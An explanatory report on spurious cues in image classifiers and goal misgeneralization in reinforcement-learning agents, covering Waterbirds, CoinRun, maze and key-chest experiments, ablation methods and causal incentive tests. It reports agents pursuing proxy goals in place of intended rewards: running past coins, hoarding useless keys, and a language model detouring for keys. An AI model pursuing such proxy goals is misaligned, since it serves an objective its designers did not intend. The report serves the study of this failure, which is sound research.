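# Proxy goals and spurious cues: what removing a feature does to a classifier and to an agent

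## Spurious cues, proxy goals and the two games used to study them

Things that occur together in a neural network's training examples may not occur together elsewhere, and this can cause two kinds of failure. A *spurious cue* is an input feature that predicted the right answer in training but does not determine it, so a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes once the correlation breaks. A *proxy goal* is an outcome that occurred together with the intended one in training, and that an agent (a system that takes actions in an environment) pursues instead when the two no longer occur together.

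A much-used example of a spurious cue is the background in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) appear against ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds against forest. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly on average, weighting each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set. It got only 60.0% right on the worst of the four combinations because it partly relied on the background to tell the birds apart. Researchers still use Waterbirds to test how classifiers handle changed conditions, for instance in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025).

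Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied a proxy goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still dodged the hazards as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

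The two cases look alike, so if deleting the background feature inside the network repairs the bird classifier, deleting some feature might also repair the CoinRun agent. The feature to delete is clear for the classifier but not for the agent. The coin already seems to have little influence on the agent. The wall at the end of the level is a candidate, but an agent without that feature might no longer run to the end, or might still run there and only fail to detect the wall when it arrives.

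### Features, and four ways to delete one

The *training distribution* is the range of situations that the training examples come from, together with how often each occurs. The *test distribution* is the corresponding range for the situations in which the system is later tested. A test on new examples from the training distribution can fail to reveal that a system relies on a spurious cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of its picture and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out in the same way, but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned to use location. Shape, the rule a person would have chosen, would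 have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its *activations*, from the numbers it receives. A *feature* here is a property of the input or the situation that an observer can read from those activations. In networks that process images, a layer computes many grids of numbers, called *channels*. Each channel roughly keeps the layout of the image, so a large number near its top left typically marks something near the top left of the image. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all.

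*Ablation* means removing or suppressing a feature in these activations. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) states the strict requirement for a single direction in a network's activity, which is that the direction's value should no longer depend on the input. Researchers ablate features in several ways that are not equivalent.

The simplest way to remove a feature is zeroing, which sets the activations that carry it to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that 0 is not necessarily a neutral value for a network. If a channel's activation is usually around 5, setting it to 0 is a large change that may disrupt much more than the feature. Some researchers therefore substitute the average activation, but this is not always safer. In the image classifiers studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, zeroing did significantly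 less damage than averaging.

Subtraction uses a *steering vector*, the difference between two sets of activations. Mini and colleagues ran their network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Subtracting the resulting vector from the activations for the maze with cheese gives exactly the activations for the maze without it. The result is only approximate once the agent has moved, or in a different maze. A fixed vector also shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, whether the feature was strong, weak or absent.

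Projecting out avoids that last problem. Suppose a feature lies along one direction in the space of activations, given by a vector v of length 1. For activations h, the product h·v measures how much of the feature is present, and the edit replaces h by

h − (h·v)v.

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing the component of h along v gives (0, 4). The result would be the same if h were (7, 4). The component along v is now zero for every input, so the network can no longer read the feature from that direction. It may still read the feature from another direction if it holds a second copy of the information there. Removing the component also removes any other information that shares the direction.

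Finally, resampling replaces some activations with those the network produces on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a version in which the experimenter draws that input at random, but one can also choose it deliberately, such as a maze with the cheese in a different place. Resampling is gentler than zeroing in one respect, because the network does produce the new values on another input. But it replaces a feature's value rather than deleting it, so an agent given cheese-related activations from such a maze still has information about the cheese's location, though that information is wrong.

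### How an agent chooses

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an environment gives rewards and training adjusts the network so that it collects more of them. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A *value function* estimates the future reward to expect from a situation. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a CoinRun agent, describes a network that computes both from a single image. It outputs a probability for each possible action, from which the program draws the next move, and one number for the expected reward. Later rewards count for less. With that study's discount of 0.999 per time step, a coin 100 steps away counts about 90% as much as a coin at hand.

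The *actor* is the part of the network that chooses actions, and the *critic* is the part that estimates value. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce. After training, the critic no longer affects which moves the agent makes. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and the critic share the same image-processing layers, so they start from the same features but may use them differently.

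Neither part needs to look ahead, whereas a *planner* compares the predicted results of several action sequences before it acts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider the possibility that a network could learn to plan without anybody having built planning in. On their account, whether a network plans depends on its internal workings and cannot be settled from behaviour alone. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. They add that image classifiers, too, are generally produced by optimization but do not optimize.

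This report uses *target* (short for optimization target) to mean the outcome that a system's choices are selected to bring about. A planner that scores its plans has a target in a fairly literal sense. For an actor that goes straight from image to action, it is much less clear what the target is or where in the network to look for it. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate learned planning.

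### CoinRun and the maze

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never played. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The character starts at the far left, and the coin, which is the only source of reward, is at the far right. Between them are saws, chasms and enemies that walk back and forth, all deadly. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin.

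The game has two versions. The original shows the character's speed in a corner of the image. The version in Procgen, a collection of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), leaves this out, which makes the game considerably harder. *Understanding RL Vision* studies the original, and Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on the Procgen version.

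In their training levels, reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any reward. The coin always stands at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so moving right, reaching the end, reaching the wall and reaching the coin all fit the training levels. This is the same ambiguity as in the stars and moons example, and it was already in the game, where the coin had been at the far right since the first version. Cobbe and colleagues had tested their agents on new levels, but these came from the same generator, so an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level would collect the same reward. At test, their coin instead stands in a random place that the character can reach.

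The second game is also from Procgen. A mouse has to find the only piece of cheese in a maze, and in the standard version the cheese can be anywhere. Here Langosco and colleagues did change the training, by fixing the cheese in the top-right corner, and tested the agent with the cheese placed at random. They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a larger top-right region. Mini and colleagues later studied fifteen of these networks, with regions from a single square up to 15 by 15, and focused on the one with a region of 5 by 5. That network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of five actions: move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode.

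The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Its paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start out the same and then split at the *decision square*. A single move there shows whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner, which makes the maze convenient for measuring the effect of an ablation. Some mazes have no decision square because the paths never split, so they can't be used to study this choice.

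Unless they state otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The CoinRun levels varied enough to teach an agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles and walls, but the coin was at the end of every one. Waterbirds differs slightly because its 4,795 training pictures include some exceptions, among them 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training picture correctly but still did badly on the rare combinations at test.

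### Where the concern came from

Researchers have long studied misleading cues in classifiers under different names, including "dataset bias", "covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect". Geirhos and colleagues brought this work together under the heading of shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on tests resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. One of their examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

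They also extended the idea to agents, but their main example was a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. The reward in that case was flawed, because pausing did avoid the loss. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it.

Hubinger and colleagues had described that second kind of failure as a possibility a year earlier. They imagined an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects. They wrote that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." People had informally discussed related worries since at least 2016, but nobody had yet shown the effect in a trained agent.

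Langosco and colleagues described this failure in a 2021 preprint, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2022. They first called it an objective robustness failure and later *goal misgeneralization*: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome. In the slides for their conference talk, they distinguish it from an agent losing its abilities, for example because someone has changed the contrast of its images. They argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that matches the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they do not guarantee the failure. The goal an agent ends up with also depends on which goals are easiest to learn with its network and training method.

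The name came from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which widened the definition beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a system pursues a goal if its behaviour is consistent with that goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally. In one example, a language model was prompted with worked arithmetic problems, each containing two unknown quantities to ask the user about. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proved that ordinary training, which maximises average reward, is susceptible to this failure whenever situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough.

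Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can resemble what happens when supervised models (those trained on labelled examples, like the bird classifier) use unreliable features, because both systems perform competently in training conditions and fail outside them. But they also think reinforcement learning permits a distinction that is hard to draw in a classifier, between capabilities, which roughly amount to understanding how the environment works, and goals, which roughly correspond to the reward. If the two failures are alike in every relevant way, an ablation that works on the bird classifier should have a counterpart in CoinRun. But if the distinction matters, deleting a feature could damage the agent's knowledge of its environment without changing its goal.

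## How to tell a cue an agent responds to from an outcome it pursues

Suppose a coin worth 10 is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor. The agent starts in the middle, next to a lamp that is green when the coin is on the right and red when the coin is on the left. There is also a switch, which costs 1 to press. It turns a red lamp green and does nothing else.

An agent that pursues the coin walks to whichever end the lamp indicates. It never presses the switch, because pressing loses it 1 and changing the lamp does not move the coin. An agent that has no use for the coin but values a green lamp at 10 presses the switch whenever the lamp is red, which leaves it 9 better off.

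Both agents respond to the lamp (the lamp agent leaves a green one alone), so a response alone does not distinguish them. Only the lamp agent acts in order to affect the lamp. Its target is a green lamp, and if the switch were behind a door, opening the door would be a means to that target. The lamp is a *cue* for the coin agent, something its decision responds to.

### Four incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this distinction precisely using *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. Some nodes represent decisions, and others represent utility, the quantity whose expected value the agent maximises. An arrow from a variable to a decision, called an *information link*, means that the agent can see the variable before it decides. The paper's definitions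 cover a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

Because the diagram cannot contain loops, the lamp needs two nodes, one for the lamp as the agent sees it and one for the lamp after the decision. The coin agent's diagram then contains the chain

coin's position → lamp as seen → decision → coin collected → utility.

The coin's position also has a direct arrow to "coin collected", and the decision also has arrows to the later lamp and to utility (because pressing lowers utility). Nothing leads from the later lamp to utility. In the lamp agent's diagram, the later lamp leads to utility and "coin collected" does not.

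Everitt and colleagues define four incentives that a variable X can have, and prove which diagrams allow each of them.

| Incentive | Question | What the diagram must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could see X before deciding? | With a link from X to the decision in place, X stays connected to the utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
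| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path from X to the decision, after deleting links from observations that fail the test above |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? | A directed path from X to utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | A directed path from the decision through X to utility |

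Here, X is "connected" to utility if at least one path between them is open. Knowing the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) closes the path through it. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is closed unless one knows B or something that B affects. If a diagram lacks the required pattern, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, but if it has the pattern, some choices will and others may not.

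In the corridor, the coin agent would earn 5 on average by guessing and earns 10 when it can see the lamp, so seeing the lamp is worth 5 to it. The lamp agent would earn 9 by pressing every time without seeing the lamp and earns 9.5 on average by pressing only when the lamp is red, so seeing the lamp is worth only 0.5 to it.

A response incentive requires that, for every optimal policy, there is some situation in which setting X from outside changes the decision. In symbols,

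D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where ε stands for everything left to chance and D_x is the decision once somebody has set X to x. If somebody turns the lamp green while the coin is on the left, the coin agent walks to the wrong end. The coin's own position has a response incentive as well, because moving the coin changes the lamp.

Value of control compares the best expected utility the agent can reach now with the best it could reach if it could also replace the rule g that determines X:

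max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

with π for the policy and U for utility. A perfect lamp leaves the coin agent nothing to gain. But if the lamp were right only 80% of the time, the agent would earn 8, and the power to repair the lamp in advance would be worth another 2. The agent has no such power, since the lamp as seen comes before the decision. Value of control therefore covers things that an agent cannot bring about. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to cause it.

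The instrumental control incentive leaves such cases out. It exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation and an alternative decision d for which

E[U_(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

Here X_d is the value X would have taken under d, while everything else stays as the actual decision left it. When the lamp is red, the lamp agent presses and ends up with 9. If the payment stayed the same but the lamp had the colour it would have had without the press, the agent would end up with −1. The lamp's later colour therefore has an instrumental control incentive. The same substitution changes nothing for the coin agent. But suppose the coin agent has walked to the correct end, and we replace "coin collected" with the value it would have had if the agent had walked to the other end. The agent's utility falls from 10 to 0, so it makes its decision in order to affect whether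 it collects the coin.

In the bird classifier, the decision is the label, and utility depends on whether the label is right. The label has no effect on the picture, so no path runs from the decision through the background to utility. The background, like every other feature of the input, can therefore be a cue for the classifier but not a target. In a game, by contrast, the agent's moves affect where the character stands, whether it takes the coin and what the agent sees next.

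Two further examples from Everitt and colleagues suggest that a cue an agent responds to and an outcome it pursues call for different repairs. In the first, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so the predictor has a response incentive on race even though it never observes race. Removing its access to the high school removes that incentive. In the second, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. Hiding an observation from the system would leave that causal path intact. Everitt and colleagues instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Ablating a feature is more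 like removing access to the high school than changing the reward.

### Fixing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) derives an experiment from much the same idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would find some other action just as good, provided that the other action was certain to cause the outcome too. Somebody who waters plants to make them grow would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car as well. He intends the payment and not the damage to the car if he would still light the fire were the car going to be destroyed anyway, but would not light it were the insurer going to pay anyway. The full definition also covers cases where several outcomes give the agent a sufficient reason only in combination.

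Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this kind of intention under the same condition as an instrumental control incentive, which is that a path runs from the decision through the outcome to utility. In the corridor, guaranteeing that the lamp will end up green stops the lamp agent from pressing but doesn't change the coin agent's behavior.

They also give a version for an observer who doesn't know the agent's utility, in which the observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. When they apply this to CoinRun, the agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments keeps heading for the end of the level even with the coin placed directly in front of it, which suggests that the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained on levels with the coin in varied places does change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

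An intervention meant to guarantee an outcome may also change a cue. In a test by Ward and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either is likelier than the literal reading of the test, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The same problem arises in games. Placing a coin in front of the character changes the image the network receives, so an agent that had only learned to approach coin-like shapes would also change course.

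### Blocked routes and detours

Another approach is to block the usual way of reaching the outcome while leaving the outcome itself unchanged. Suppose the lamp is green, a barrier blocks the corridor on the right, and a second passage leads from the left-hand end round to the coin. An agent pursuing the coin turns left and takes the second passage, while an agent with the fixed response "if green, step right" pushes against the barrier.

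The test goes back at least to *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918; first published in 1890), which compares Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever and never go around its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way to reach her. "With the filings the path is fixed," James wrote, whereas for the lover the end is fixed and the path can vary. He took this pursuit of ends by varying means as the mark of a mind.

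One of James's own examples complicates the test. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. It can vary its means with only a spinal cord, and James described such wiping movements as almost machine-like in their regularity. Passing the test therefore shows that behaviour is organised around an outcome, but not that the animal compares alternatives before it acts. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of mazes may pass because it has learned the right first step for many kinds of obstruction. Failure is also ambiguous, since an agent may be pursuing the coin but be unable to find the other passage.

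Psychologists who study animals use a related method, *reward devaluation*, in which they make an outcome stop being rewarding. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. If the experimenter moves the water and the rat soon stops running to the old place, that counts as evidence of a goal, while continuing to run there suggests a habit. The maze agent that runs to the top-right corner after the cheese has moved behaves like the rat with the habit, but it would do the same if its goal were to reach the corner. Devaluing the cheese can therefore show that the agent isn't pursuing the cheese, but not whether it is pursuing something else.

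Researchers working on *shard theory* proposed a test in which several possible targets compete. The theory predicts that a reinforcement learning agent comes to value many of the things that accompanied reward during its training. Udell (2022), in *Team Shard Status Report*, listed three possibilities for what an agent trained on CoinRun values: only coins, a handful of proxies for getting coins, or all of the proxies that worked in training. The theory mostly predicts the third, and the first would nearly refute it.

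In the discussion below the post, a member of the team explained that one can test whether an agent pursues a proxy by taking the agent out of its training conditions and offering it several proxies at once, placed so that going for one means a detour from another. If moving a proxy closer can draw the agent off its route, the agent must value that proxy to some degree, since it would not otherwise go out of its way for it.

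The test can also give a rough estimate of how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 reward per step and will take up to 30 extra steps on its way to the end wall to get a coin. Then the coin is worth about 3 units of reward to it. This is more informative than counting the coins the agent picks up, because it may pick up a coin only because the coin lies in its path.

The team was switching from CoinRun to text adventures at the time, and the post includes no results from the test. It does describe a related observation from Minecraft. An OpenAI agent trained to make a diamond pickaxe, which normally has to start by gathering wood, received a full stack of diamonds at the outset. It still began punching trees and making basic tools. It looks as if the means had become ends, but training had also rewarded these intermediate steps, so the agent may just have been doing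 what earned reward. It was also not very competent. One commenter on the post doubted that such agents can teach us anything about values, since they might be collections of "if a, do b" heuristics that follow a script whatever the situation. The detour test doesn't settle that objection either, because a rule such as "approach a coin within ten squares" would also produce detours that depend on distance.

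### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues approach the problem statistically. Instead of changing the environment in a chosen way, they ask whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains the path that a system takes. They build on a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg published in 2018, which contrasts *agents*, whose behaviour serves a reward function R, with *devices*, which are policies d that nobody has optimised for anything. For a path τ they calculate

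p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

In the first line, p_agt(τ) is the average probability of the path for agents with each goal on a list, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand, η_agt(R). The second line does the same for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. The same quantities indicate which goal the policy seems to have, because the probability of R given the path is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

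A simple test of this used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in which each possible goal is a square to reach. The paths came from scripts that imitate four kinds of policy, not from trained networks. The third script imitates a policy that has memorised one path and moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches that path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
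| Goal in its training position, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy follows it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. The method separates a policy that goes efficiently to the wrong square from one that is lost, as the definition was meant to do. The rival explanation was weak, though. It relied on devices that could sense only the kind of square directly ahead, so it had little chance of accounting for a direct route across the grid.

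Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has limited practical use because it needs a sensible prior over goals, which is generally hard to write down, and because the calculations soon become intractable in large or complex environments. One can list every square on a grid as a possible goal, but a list for CoinRun would have to include the coin, the wall, the end of the level and whatever else the network might have picked up on.

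*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. First, in very simple settings, such as a single choice between two actions, any policy has such a short description that positing a goal cannot shorten it. Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accident for agency. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

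### Hard cases

In CoinRun, the coin is both a cue the agent sees and an outcome it pursues. The diagram can represent this as it did the lamp, with one node for the coin's position, which reaches the agent through the image, and another for whether the character collects the coin. An agent that pursues the coin has a response incentive on the first node and an instrumental control incentive on the second. But the network could use a single feature both to detect the coin and to pursue it. If the agent stops going to the coin after an ablation, it may no longer detect the coin or may no longer pursue it, and its path may not be enough to tell which.

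"Move right" is harder to classify because it is a direction rather than an outcome. It can be turned into an outcome, such as the character's final distance from the left edge, and an agent with that target would step left to get around an obstacle. Alternatively, moving right may just be what the policy does in most situations. In that case, the policy does not act for the sake of any later variable, so the diagram has no place for a target. The gridworld calculation cannot represent this second possibility as a goal, since its list contains only squares to reach. Langosco and colleagues distinguish "directional" from "location" proxies and favour the directional one for the CoinRun actor, partly because of a test with an end wall that the character could pass through. That leaves open whether the actor has the direction as a target or moves right out of habit.

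In the third case, an agent seems to have learned to pursue a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues adapted another Procgen game into a maze with keys and chests, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but at test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

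The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This earned it no extra reward and lowered its return, because later rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this because keys give more frequent guidance than chests. In the diagram, the training levels have a path from the decision through keys and then chests to utility, so an optimal agent would pursue keys as a means of opening chests. Once it had enough keys for the remaining chests, it would leave any others, because they would add nothing to utility. The trained agent passes something like the detour test for keys, since it delays the rewarded outcome to get them.

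The agent's behaviour toward keys it had already collected complicates the conclusion that keys had become its target. The game displays these keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An agent that aimed to possess keys would have no reason to do this. A learned tendency to approach anything that looks like a key explains the behaviour at least as well. In that case, the agent was responding to the sight of a key as a cue rather than trying to possess keys.

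Language models show a milder form of the same attraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally good paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. They conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always override this association.

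They also found a reason not to infer goals from suboptimal moves alone. In separate tests without keys, they trained a small network to read the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, then compared the model's moves with that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded one. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the intended square with an inaccurate map. A detour can therefore come from an error in the map as well as from a second target.

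### Optimal agents and trained networks

The main limit of the incentive definitions is that they describe optimal behaviour for a given utility, not what a trained network contains. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and without any knowledge of how the agent works, by assuming that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The diagrams also need a correct account of what causes what, and they do not show the relative strength of incentives.

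In the bird classification task, if a bird's appearance settles whether it is a waterbird, the background adds no information and some optimal classifier ignores it, so there is no response incentive on the background. Sagawa and colleagues' network relied on the background anyway. In CoinRun, the reward in Langosco and colleagues' training levels gives an agent an instrumental control incentive on collecting the coin, but the agent they trained generally ran past it. Drawing the diagram with a different utility, under which running to the end is optimal, would only restate this behaviour. The incentives would match, but that would not show that anything in the network evaluates outcomes by that utility. Critics go further and argue that a trained policy is only a classifier over actions.

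Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. Going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the odds on the cheese's position were reversed and the mouse knew, it would go left instead.

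A trained network generally doesn't adapt like this, because its policy is frozen once training ends. It can react to a change visible in its input, as far as its training prepared it to, but if the consequences of its moves change in a way its input doesn't show, it carries on as before. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the learned policy is not in general an agent, but that the policy and its training process together form one. Under the calculation with agents and devices, however, a frozen policy that goes straight to the wrong square is almost certainly an agent. This disagreement matters for ablation because researchers usually ablate a finished network, when no training process remains to adjust the policy to the edit.

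## What ablating a spurious feature does to a classifier

Ablation can repair a trained bird classifier because the classifier computes the label from the features through a fixed calculation. If an edit removes a feature from that calculation, the feature stops influencing the label, and no later step restores its influence.

Suppose the classifier calculates

score = shape + 2 × background,

where shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, background is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on water scores 3. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier calls it a landbird. With the background term set to 0, both pictures score 1 and the classifier gets both right. A learned reward function that reads a spurious cue can contain the same kind of error.

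Real networks can come close to this sum. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a Waterbirds network's scores for a picture roughly equal its scores for the background alone plus its scores for the bird alone. They also replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. This raised accuracy on the worst group of pictures from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on the usual mixture, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained on pictures with no exceptions. A network trained with balanced backgrounds got 94.7% on the grey pictures. So all three networks had learned to recognise the birds about equally well, but the first two had given the background too much weight.

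Removing the background can cause errors, because the background often indicates the correct label. If a waterbird on water is half hidden, its shape might contribute −0.5 to the score and the background +2, for a total of 1.5 and a correct label. Without the background, the score is −0.5 and the classifier gets the picture wrong. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this effect on Waterbirds. Removing the cue from the picture raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 93.0% on pictures where the two agree.

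### When the network holds a second copy

Now suppose the network carries the background twice:

score = shape + 2 × (first copy) + 1.5 × (second copy).

A waterbird on land scores −2.5. Zeroing the first copy of the background feature leaves 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the label is still wrong. Only zeroing both copies gives 1. In *redundant encoding* like this, the same information is present in more than one place, so removing one copy leaves another available. An experimenter who zeroed only the first copy and looked only at the label might conclude that the background had nothing to do with the error. Researchers have also found redundancy in game-playing agents.

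Something similar happens when researchers remove a single feature from a real classifier. Many of these experiments use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight such features one at a time in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing a feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and suppressing it only where it was strongest lowered the score by 0.007. Blurring parts of the image had a much larger effect, so the classifier's evidence was probably spread over several features and locations.

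A cue can also spread as the picture passes through the layers. Wang and Lu took pairs of pictures with and without a cue. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the picture without it. In the earlier layers this undid much of the cue's effect on the score. In later layers it stopped working for 86% to 93% of the pairs, typically from a point 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The best edit before that point beat the best edit after it by 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points on the worst combination. But they edited only the cue's original position, so a late edit to the whole layer might still work.

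To study how this reliance arises in training, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained matched networks in which some blocks of layers learned from pictures with a spurious cue and the other blocks from pictures without one. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers mostly by losing features that would have identified the object. Ablation is less able to fix the second problem because it can't restore missing features. Judging by the results on grey backgrounds, this loss of features seems to be small on Waterbirds.

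### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues reweight the features instead of removing them. They first train the whole network as usual. Then they keep the other layers fixed and replace the last layer, which turns features into a label, with a new one fitted on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. In this set the background predicts the bird correctly only half the time, so a fit to the scoring example would give it a weight near 0. Redundant copies matter less here because the fit reweights every copy that reaches the last layer.

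On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being a woman, worst-group accuracy at recognising hair colour rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The method depends on the network having learned the intended feature. In a harder test, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a garment or a vehicle, and the digit matched the label in every training picture. The networks got 0% right on the worst mismatched combination. A new last layer could still identify garments with high accuracy, but it did less well with vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than digits.

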